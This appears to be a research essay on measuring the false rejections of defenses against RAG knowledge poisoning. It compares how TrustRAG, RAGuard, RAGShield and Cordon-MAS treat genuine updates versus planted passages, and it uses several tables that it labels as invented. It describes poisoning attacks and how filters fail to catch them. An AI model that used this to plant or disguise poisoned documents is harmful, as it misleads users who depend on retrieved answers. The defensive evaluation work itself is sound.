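Whether a conflicting document is likely to be right also depends on the kind of fact. A document that contradicts a well-known birthplace is probably mistaken or planted, because birthplaces don't change. Companies regularly change CEOs, so a document that names a different CEO is much more likely to be a real update, even before considering other evidence. A defense could take this into account, though Astute RAG and TrustRAG do not.

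Better evidence comes from outside the text, such as who published the document, how it entered the collection, and whether sources the attacker doesn't control report the same thing. As an invented example, suppose a company's own website confirms 90% of genuine changes within a week and 1% of planted ones. The likelihood ratio for poison over a genuine update is then 0.99/0.10, or about 10, if the confirmation is missing, and 0.01/0.90, or 1/90, if it is present. In the example above, the odds start at 10 planted documents to 40 updates. They become about 2.5 to 1 in favor of poison without a confirmation, and 360 to 1 in favor of an update with one.

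### Ways to restore a right answer

A tester who wants to keep using made-up documents has to supply a reason why the system should trust them over conflicting information. The three common ways to do this each leave out part of the real problem.

If a question concerns an invented entity, such as a company that does not exist, the document is the only possible source and its answer is correct by definition. But the model has no belief for the document to contradict, so a memory-based defense would ideally write "I don't know" and let the document through. The test would therefore miss cases where a defense rejects a correct document because it contradicts the model's belief. The study by Zahraei and colleagues supports this. On political, historical and unsettled scientific claims, where models hold no firm belief, the gap between agreeable and contrary documents was near zero when the prompt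 asked directly for a summary. Invented entities are still useful for measuring losses with other causes, such as TrustRAG's similarity filter or its rule against bare answers.

A tester can use a private collection, such as a company's handbook, and declare it authoritative. If the handbook allows 45 days for a refund and the model's default answer is 30, the model is wrong. Such conflicts are closer to real use, but the default answer reflects a general pattern rather than a fact the model learned about this company. Retrieved text may therefore override it more easily than it would override the name of a famous chief executive. The test also assumes that the handbook can be trusted, although insiders can edit a company's files.

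**A tester can instruct the model which source to follow.** FaithEval's prompt restricts the model to the passage, which makes the passage's answer the right one. ClashEval compares a strict prompt, which forbids the model to use its own knowledge, with a loose one that invites reasonable judgment. GPT-4 followed documents less under the loose prompt. This method works with real entities, about which the model has strong beliefs. But an operator who fears poisoning can't tell the model to trust every document. The instruction would also contradict the prompts of the defense under test, so the tester might only measure which instruction the model follows.

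Instructions can also lower accuracy on ordinary passages. When Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" where sources disagree, accuracy on passages without conflicts fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

### Three versions of one question

A better test combines real changes with altered documents. Zahraei and colleagues paired a claim that fits the model's prior knowledge with one that contradicts it. They held everything else constant, which let them detect a gap of only 3.8 points with 940 pairs. A genuine update, however, is true and still contradicts the model's prior knowledge. PFaithBench varies whether the passage contains the answer at all. Testing a defense against poisoning requires a third version of each question.

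The tester starts with a changed fact that the model still gets wrong from memory, such as who runs Apple, and gives the system five documents. Only the fifth document varies between tests, and the other four don't give the new name.

| Version | The fifth document | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| True update | A genuine report that names John Ternus | Accept it |
| Altered document | The same report with another executive's name in place of his | No agreed answer |
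| Poisoned document | A text with that same false name, written and inserted as an attacker would do it | Reject it |

The first two versions differ only in whether the name is true, and the last two contain the same false name but differ in how it reaches the system. Let a, b and c be the percentages of questions on which the system gives the fifth document's answer in the first, second and third versions. The results below are invented.

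| System | True update (a) | Altered document (b) | Poisoned document (c) | a − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 90 | 88 | 92 | −2 |
| Defense X | 31 | 29 | 27 | 4 |
| Defense Y | 85 | 83 | 27 | 58 |
| Defense Z | 84 | 35 | 27 | 57 |

Testing only poisoned documents would show that all three defenses reduce attack success from 92% to 27%. If a paper tested only altered documents, plain RAG would rank first for faithfulness, just ahead of Defense Y. Testing all three versions shows how the defenses differ. Defense X treats every contradiction alike, so users lose about two thirds of the true updates, while Defense Y detects something about the attack and keeps nearly all of them.

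Defense Z looks even better than Y, but it accepts the true name and rejects the false one in otherwise identical reports, so it must have some information about who got the job. The model may have learned the news after all, in which case the question no longer tests outdated memory. Or the false name may be less plausible. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that, on date-dependent questions, models accepted a substitute more readily when it was a valid answer from another time or place than when it was a random name. The tester should therefore repeat the memory check and choose a substitute who could well have been appointed.

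If a defense uses only the text, and the model has no information about the change, the defense cannot tell the true report from the altered one, so a and b must rise and fall together. This means b also estimates how often an attacker would succeed by getting a convincingly altered copy of a real report into the collection. The poisoned documents succeed against Defense Y 27% of the time (c), but by this estimate an altered report would succeed 83% of the time. To lower b without lowering a, the defense would need evidence from outside the text. Testing that would require giving the altered report a different publisher or route into the collection.

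Two controls make the comparison more reliable. One is a harmless edit to the true report, such as replacing "John Ternus" with another correct form of his name. If accuracy falls, the editing itself is causing errors, as it did for Longpre and colleagues. The other is a second run in which some of the four fixed documents confirm the new name. Other sources usually confirm a real change within days, and a defense that rejects a single report may accept it once others agree. The mix of documents can have a large effect. In *Rich Knowledge Sources*, the model gave the substitute answer 9.5% of the time when researchers altered a quarter of the passages for a set of Natural Questions, and 48.8% of the time when they altered three quarters.

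The poisoned version also has to cover more than one attack. If every planted text comes from the same program, a defense can score well by recognizing that program's style, which would make the gap between a and c larger in the test than in real use.

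## How should false rejections be counted and reported?

Once a test set contains questions on which a defense could reject something true, the tester has to decide what to count. A defense can discard a genuine document without changing any answer, and it can lose a correct answer without discarding any document. Three rates separate these outcomes, all measured with no poisoned documents in the collection:

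- The document removal rate is the number of genuine documents that the defense discards, divided by the number of genuine documents that the retriever returned. Papers on attack detection call it the false-positive rate.
- The lost-answer rate is the number of questions that plain RAG answers correctly and the defended system does not, divided by the number that plain RAG answers correctly.
- The refusal rate is the number of questions that the system declines to answer, divided by the number asked.

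This invented example tests three defenses on the same 100 questions. The retriever returns five genuine documents for each question, 500 in all, and plain RAG answers 80 questions correctly. The similarity filter deletes groups of similar documents. The memory check discards documents that contradict the model. The citation check refuses to answer when a classifier cannot confirm the answer from the cited text.

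| | Similarity filter | Memory check | Citation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents removed | 150 of 500 (30%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 0 of 500 |
| Correct answers lost | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Questions refused | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Wrong answers put right | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Clean accuracy | 79% | 81% | 56% |
| Document-right conflicts lost | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

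The similarity filter removes 150 documents but loses only two answers, because other documents usually contain the same facts. The memory check removes ten documents, eight of which were the only source of the right answer. The citation check removes none and loses the most answers. Ranking the three by document removal rate would almost reverse their ranking by answers lost.

The last row covers only document-right conflicts, in which the model's memory is wrong and the documents are right. The memory check has the best clean accuracy of the three but still loses eight of these ten questions. The published figures for Astute RAG are consistent with any loss rate from zero to about 38%.

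The refusal and lost-answer rates overlap, so adding them would count some questions twice. Of the 30 questions that the citation check refuses, 24 are also lost answers. Plain RAG would have answered the other six incorrectly.

The document removal rate doesn't suit Astute RAG or the second stage of TrustRAG, which regroup or rewrite passages instead of only discarding them. The lost-answer rate is the main measure for these methods. When a source document contains the correct answer, a tester can also log whether the rewritten text still contains it.

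The lost-answer rate also needs a control, because the 80 questions that plain RAG answered correctly include some that it got right by luck. If plain RAG misses three of those 80 when run again, a harmless defense would also lose about three.

### What published evaluations report

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), an October preprint, surveys 21 published evaluations of defenses against RAG poisoning. It finds that 12 report no false-positive rate at the operating point, the threshold or rule that the defense uses. Eleven of the 21 used 100 target questions per dataset.

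The count of 12 is slightly harsh. It appears to include RobustRAG, which combines answers and has no detector to rate, and a defense whose developers give only a target false-positive rate. It also appears to include TrustRAG, although Zhou and colleagues report the share of clean documents that their filter keeps, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Excluding these three leaves nine evaluations with no false-positive figure, which is still a large share for a field whose defenses work by discarding text.

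Kumar and Sahaym also ran several defenses on collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents from four subject areas. For each question, the candidates included passages planted using the PoisonedRAG method. The table gives the share of genuine documents that each defense removed. DRS, in the last row, flags documents whose embeddings deviate in directions where genuine ones hardly vary.

| Defense | General (NQ) | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average |
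|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% | 24.4% |
| RAGuard | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| DRS | 15.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

With the same thresholds, TrustRAG's filter removed two thirds of the genuine financial documents and almost none of the medical ones. Financial reports repeat a lot of wording and layout, so genuine passages may look like a planted batch. The average removal rate of 24.4% describes none of the four collections well, and an operator would need the figure for documents like their own.

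The experiment is small, with each figure based on 40 questions with ten candidate documents apiece, one small retrieval model, and collections about a hundredth of the size that other papers use. The results in the table come from reimplementations, though on NQ the released TrustRAG code gave a similar 12.2%. The test covers only TrustRAG's clustering stage, not the comparison with the model's memory. Kumar and Sahaym dropped a planned test with legitimate updates and acknowledge that they never separate poison from a genuine correction.

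#### TrustRAG

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of documents that TrustRAG's first stage keeps when there is no attack. They tested three embedding models, with and without the check on shared wording. Each cell gives the share kept with the check, then without it.

| Collection | SimCSE | BERT | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 85.0% / 52.6% | 74.2% / 52.0% | 87.6% / 51.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.8% / 49.0% | 76.2% / 49.0% | 81.0% / 49.6% |
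| MS-MARCO | 70.6% / 52.4% | 70.4% / 51.8% | 66.8% / 47.8% |

Without the wording check, the filter discards about half of all genuine documents. The check raises the share it keeps to between 66.8% and 87.6%. These numbers are useful, and few other papers on defenses report them.

Retention rates don't show how the losses are spread across questions. The filter deletes documents in groups, so it probably removes several from some questions and none from others. If each deletion removes about half of a question's documents, as it does without the check, then removing 29% of the MS-MARCO documents means deleting some from about six questions in ten. Retention rates also don't show whether the discarded documents mattered. With the first stage alone, clean accuracy changed by between −6 and +2 points across three language models and three question sets, which suggests that many of them didn't.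 Discarded documents are more likely to matter on a question whose answer has changed.

The figures also cover only the first stage, before the model has written anything from memory. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough hint about the second stage, because it tests TrustRAG as a competitor to its own defense. With no attack, TrustRAG's removal rates were 20.5% on NQ, 33.1% on HotpotQA and 47.2% on MS-MARCO, 5 to 18 points above the first stage's rates with its default embeddings. The paper describes TrustRAG as clustering the texts and then using an internal assessment to eliminate suspicious ones, so its count may include documents that the second stage rejected. The gap could equally come from other differences in setup.

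Under attack, the same defense on the same question set has very different published rates.

| Measurement of TrustRAG on NQ | Condition | Genuine documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, first stage | No attack | 15.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues | No attack | 20.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 55.2% |
| Kumar and Sahaym, released code for first stage | PoisonedRAG, ten candidates | 12.2% |

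A false rejection rate between 12% and 55% depends on which stage the tester counted, how many documents the retriever returned, and how many of them were poisoned. It is hardly a property of the defense itself, so a paper has to report all three details with the rate.

#### RAGuard

Cheng and colleagues propose RAGuard, a defense that retrieves 15 texts instead of five, discards suspicious ones, and passes the best five that remain to the model. It has no memory check. It treats a text as suspicious if one half is much less predictable than the other to a small language model, if either half is very unpredictable, or if the text is unusually similar to the question.

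RAGuard's false-positive rate is reported to be typically below 6%, but five of the 25 published rates are higher. With no attack, the rate ranged from 2.3% to 6.3% over five collections, and under attack it reached 9.9%. In the table from Kumar and Sahaym, it averages 9.8%. That is close to the design limit of 10%, since the method allows each of its four cutoffs to reject 2.5% of ordinary texts.

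Cheng and colleagues write that the clean content RAGuard deletes is generally irrelevant or of low quality. Their system answered 99.8% to 100% of questions correctly with no attack, which fits that claim. But plain RAG scores 69% to 82% on questions from the same three datasets in the TrustRAG paper, so either Cheng and colleagues scored answers more leniently or their questions were easier. When nearly every question is easy, deleting a document rarely makes the system answer wrongly.

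The similarity rule also works against the claim. Texts that closely match a question can be poisoned, but they can also be clean and highly relevant, such as the headline "John Ternus is Apple's new chief executive". RAGuard replaces a deleted text with the next one in the ranking, which helps only if that text contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues themselves found that most questions have at most five relevant clean texts in the collection.

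Their description of the cutoffs shows why papers should document an operating point exactly. They set each cutoff from 1,000 texts sampled at random from the collection. Taken literally, a similarity cutoff set this way would reject almost everything, because the 15 best matches among millions of texts are bound to be more similar to the question than nearly all random texts. The low published rates suggest that the experiments set this cutoff differently. Kumar and Sahaym used retrieved clean documents in their version.

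#### RAGShield

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defense for government collections. The defense admits only documents with a valid digital signature, then checks new documents against those already in the collection. In a test with 500 passages and 200 benign questions, it rejected nothing by mistake, with a 95% interval of zero to about 2% for the false-positive rate.

The interval is the best feature of this report. For zero errors in n trials, the Wilson method that Patil uses gives an upper limit of

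z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96,

which is 3.84/203.84, or 1.9%, for 200 trials. So the result does not show that the rate is zero, only that it is probably below 2% on questions like these.

The content checks run only on newly added documents, and all 63 new documents in the test were attacks, so the checks had no genuine documents to wrongly reject. One check flags a new document if it is on the same topic as an official document but not nearly identical to it. Another flags it if too few existing documents resemble it. A third flags it if it lies too far from the average for its topic. A genuine amendment could fail all three, especially on the day of publication.

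One of the attacks changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The US tax authority adjusts the real figure for inflation in most years, and a notice of the new amount would look much like that attack. Patil argues that real policy changes appear in several documents, such as a regulation, guidance and an official notice. This argument is reasonable once all of those documents are available, and a test could measure how many genuine changes the system rejects before then.

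#### Cordon-MAS

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) divide the work among several copies of a language model so that the one writing the answer never sees the retrieved text. One copy turns the documents into short factual claims, an auditor rejects risky claims, and a gate decides whether the remaining claims can support an answer. Their main measure of clean performance, "clean utility", is the share of clean questions that the system answers at all, so a wrong answer counts as a success.

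Cordon-MAS answered 60% of clean questions on average, ranging from 40% on HotpotQA to 79% on MS-MARCO, and refused the rest. TrustRAG answered 73%, and the other systems answered everything. Yu and colleagues also report the share answered correctly, which is more informative. It was about 49% for Cordon-MAS and 53% for plain RAG.

One defense of refusals is that a refused question is never answered wrongly, while plain RAG gave wrong answers to 47% of questions with no sign of doubt. This is a serious argument for a medical or legal service, and a reason to report refusals separately from wrong answers. But when the system had the right document, a refusal still deprives the user of the answer.

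The two overall shares also don't show how many correct answers the defense lost. If Cordon-MAS answers correctly only where plain RAG does, it loses 4 of every 53 correct answers. If it instead loses 15 and gains 11 on questions plain RAG got wrong, the totals are the same but the lost-answer rate is 28%. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two systems question by question. With 50 questions per dataset, the 50% of NQ questions that the system answered also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

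The auditor has no memory check, but its rule is hard on recent news. It scores each claim as

R = I · (1 − S),

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. It rejects any claim above 0.65. The first report of a new chief executive changes the answer a great deal and has no support yet. With I = 0.8 and S = 0, its score is 0.8, so the auditor rejects it.

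Other papers give no number for the false-positive rate in the abstract, where most readers look. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that its defense detects more than 85% of poisoned contexts and cuts attack success by 88.74% on average, but describes the false-positive rate only as "very low".

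### Why a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Many detectors give each document a suspicion score and reject those above a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every poisoned document ranks above every genuine one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

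AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If genuine documents score between 0.6 and 0.7 and poisoned ones between 0.8 and 0.9, AUROC is 1. Rejecting documents that score above 0.75 would then remove only the poisoned ones, but rejecting those above 0.5 would remove every document.

Kumar and Sahaym demonstrate the opposite error with their own scorer, which had learned to treat short documents as poison because their planted medical passages were shorter than genuine ones. When they padded the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words, AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, a score that many papers would present as a success. But at the threshold in use, the scorer missed 98.6% of the poison. At a threshold that would reject 5% of genuine documents, it missed 32.1%.

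These failures are missed attacks, not false rejections, and they come from one scorer that its developers don't recommend. But rejection rates can shift in the same way. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted medical passages with ordinary sentences, the share of genuine documents removed by RAGDefender, which has no score to rank by, rose from 5.5% to 59.9%, although neither the defense nor the genuine documents had changed.

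AUROC is especially misleading for changed facts because they are rare. Take the earlier mix of 950 ordinary documents, 40 genuine updates and 10 planted ones, and suppose that a detector gives the updates and the planted documents the same high score because they contradict the model's memory. Its AUROC is still

(950 + 0.5 × 40) / 990 = 0.98.

If the defense rejects everything with the high score, it removes only 40 of 990 documents (4%) overall, but it loses every update. A reader would notice the loss only if the paper also gave a removal rate for the updates alone.

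### Why each rate needs an interval

A false rejection rate can look precise even when it is based on only a few documents. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released TrustRAG code on the top five documents for each of 100 NQ questions, the filter removed 9.5% of the genuine documents. But planted passages took an average of 4.79 of the five places, so there were only 21 genuine documents in total, and the filter removed two of them. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0% to 28.6%.

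In that run, the top five documents were all poisoned for 86 questions, and TrustRAG let no documents through for 84. A high detection rate under such conditions is weak evidence that the filter can separate good documents from bad ones, since there were hardly any good ones to keep.

Documents retrieved for one question are not independent, just as questions about one event are not, particularly when a filter deletes the documents in groups. The 66.5% removal rate on the financial collection comes from about 200 genuine documents. If they were independent, the confidence interval would be about 7 points either way. If the filter always kept or deleted a question's documents together, the effective sample size would be 40 questions, and the interval would be about 15 points either way. Kumar and Sahaym therefore resample whole questions.

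Evaluations should report the measured false rejection rate even when a method sets a target rate, because the two can differ widely. DRS sets its threshold so that 1% of clean documents should exceed it, but the four measured rates average 10.3%. An earlier draft by Kumar and Sahaym reported 94.5% on the medical collection because they had fitted the method to too few clean documents. After they corrected the fit, the rate was 3.5%. Errors in reimplementation can therefore distort the measured rate, and thresholds set on small samples can be unreliable. With 200 clean documents, the 99th percentile is roughly the second-highest score, so a single unusual document can move it.

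The rate for document-right conflicts usually has the smallest denominator and so the widest interval. If a defense loses none of 20 conflicts, the Wilson upper limit is still 16%. To claim that a defense is harmless on changed facts, a paper needs enough of these conflicts to satisfy a non-inferiority margin set in advance.

### What rejecting a contradiction costs when few are poisoned

Even when a defense has a low false-positive rate, nearly everything it rejects can be genuine, because genuine documents far outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose a system retrieves 1,000 documents that contradict the model's memory. Ten are poisoned, and the other 990 are updates, corrections of the model's errors and other genuine text. If a defense rejects 95% of the poisoned documents and 30% of the genuine ones, it rejects on average 9.5 poisoned documents and 297 genuine ones, so about 97% of the documents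 it rejects are genuine.

| | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (10) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Genuine (990) | 297 | 693 |

The filter detects 95% of poisoned documents, but it rejects 297 clean documents along with 9.5 poisoned ones, so only 3.1% of the documents it rejects are poisoned.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what each mistake costs. Let r be the cost of admitting a poisoned document relative to the cost of losing a genuine one, and let p be the probability that a given document is poisoned. Admitting it has an expected cost of p · r, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when p · r is larger than 1 − p, which means when

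p > 1 / (1 + r).

This threshold is a standard result in decision theory, and Kumar and Sahaym use it to set their scorer's operating point. In the example, p is 9.5/306.5 for a rejected document, so blocking is worthwhile only if r exceeds 297/9.5, or about 31. They try r values of 1, 5, 10 and 20, and at all four, admitting these documents would give a lower expected loss than blocking them.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on how common poisoned documents are. The table varies only the number of poisoned documents and keeps the two rejection rates fixed.

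| Poisoned among 1,000 | Poisoned stopped | Genuine lost | Blocking pays if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 299.7 | 315 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 297 | 31 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 285 | 6 |
| 100 | 95 | 270 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 475 | 150 | 0.3 |

The bottom row resembles a common test design, in which five of every ten candidate documents are planted. Blocking is worthwhile there even if losing a genuine document is three times as harmful as admitting a poisoned one. A defense tuned on such a test will be much too strict for ordinary traffic, but it may be about right for a question that an attacker has targeted, where planted documents can outnumber genuine ones.

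In some applications, r is far above 31. If a planted page can redirect a company's payments to a thief's account, losing a few hundred documents may be acceptable. For a question about who runs a company, it is harder to argue that answering with the name the attacker planted is 31 times worse than answering with last year's name.

Counting documents also overstates both kinds of harm, since many documents don't affect the answer. Suppose one in four of the lost genuine documents would have given the user a correct answer that is now missing, and one in two admitted poisoned documents produces a wrong one. The defense then loses 74.25 correct answers to prevent 4.75 wrong ones, and the break-even ratio drops to about 16. An evaluation that reports lost answers as well as removed documents lets an operator do this calculation with real figures.

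A system can also send a flagged document to a person, and Kumar and Sahaym include this third option in their cost formula. With r = 20, admitting the 306.5 flagged documents costs as much as losing 190 genuine documents (9.5 × 20), and blocking them costs 297. If the reviewers make no mistakes, reviewing is the cheapest choice whenever one review costs less than 0.62 of a lost genuine document.

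The formula requires p to be a probability calibrated to the poisoning rate the system meets in use. Kumar and Sahaym trained their scorer on candidates that were 34% poisoned and ran it on sets that were 9% to 75% poisoned, where its probabilities were sometimes badly wrong. Neither Astute RAG nor TrustRAG outputs the probability that a document is poisoned. An operator can still estimate a single p for all rejected documents by having people check a sample of them.

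### A table that a paper could adopt

Each rate below appears with its count so readers can recompute it or pool it with other results. The numbers are for the invented memory check in the first table, plus a second run of plain RAG that lost one answer and an attack test with 100 poisoned documents.

| What to report | Count | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in clean accuracy | Answers gained minus answers lost, over all questions | (9 − 8)/100 = +1 point | −7 to +9 points |
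| Genuine documents removed | Removed, over genuine documents retrieved | 10/500 = 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Correct answers lost | Lost, over questions plain RAG answered correctly | 8/80 = 10% | 5% to 19% |
| Same, for a second run of plain RAG | Lost, over the same questions | 1/80 = 1% | 0% to 7% |
| Wrong answers put right | Gained, over questions plain RAG answered wrongly | 9/20 = 45% | 26% to 66% |
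| Questions refused | Refused, over all questions | 0/100 = 0% | 0% to 4% |
| Document-right conflicts lost | Lost, over questions wrong from memory and right with documents | 8/10 = 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Poisoned documents missed | Admitted, over poisoned documents retrieved | 5/100 = 5% | 2% to 11% |

The interval for removed documents assumes that the ten came from ten different questions. If several came from the same question, the tester should compute the interval by resampling questions.

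A short note with the table should give the threshold or rule, how and on what data the developers set it, and whether it stayed the same for every row. It should also give the number of documents retrieved per question, the share of them poisoned in the attack test, and the stages of the defense that the document count covers. The note should state the denominator of that count, because a share of the whole collection, such as the 1.8% of NQ that CleanBase flagged, is not comparable with a share of retrieved documents. AUROC can go beside these figures if the defense produces scores.

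Ten conflicts are enough to show that something is wrong with the memory check in the example, but the true loss could be anywhere from half of such questions to nearly all of them. To estimate an 80% loss to within 10 points, a tester needs about 60 conflicts.
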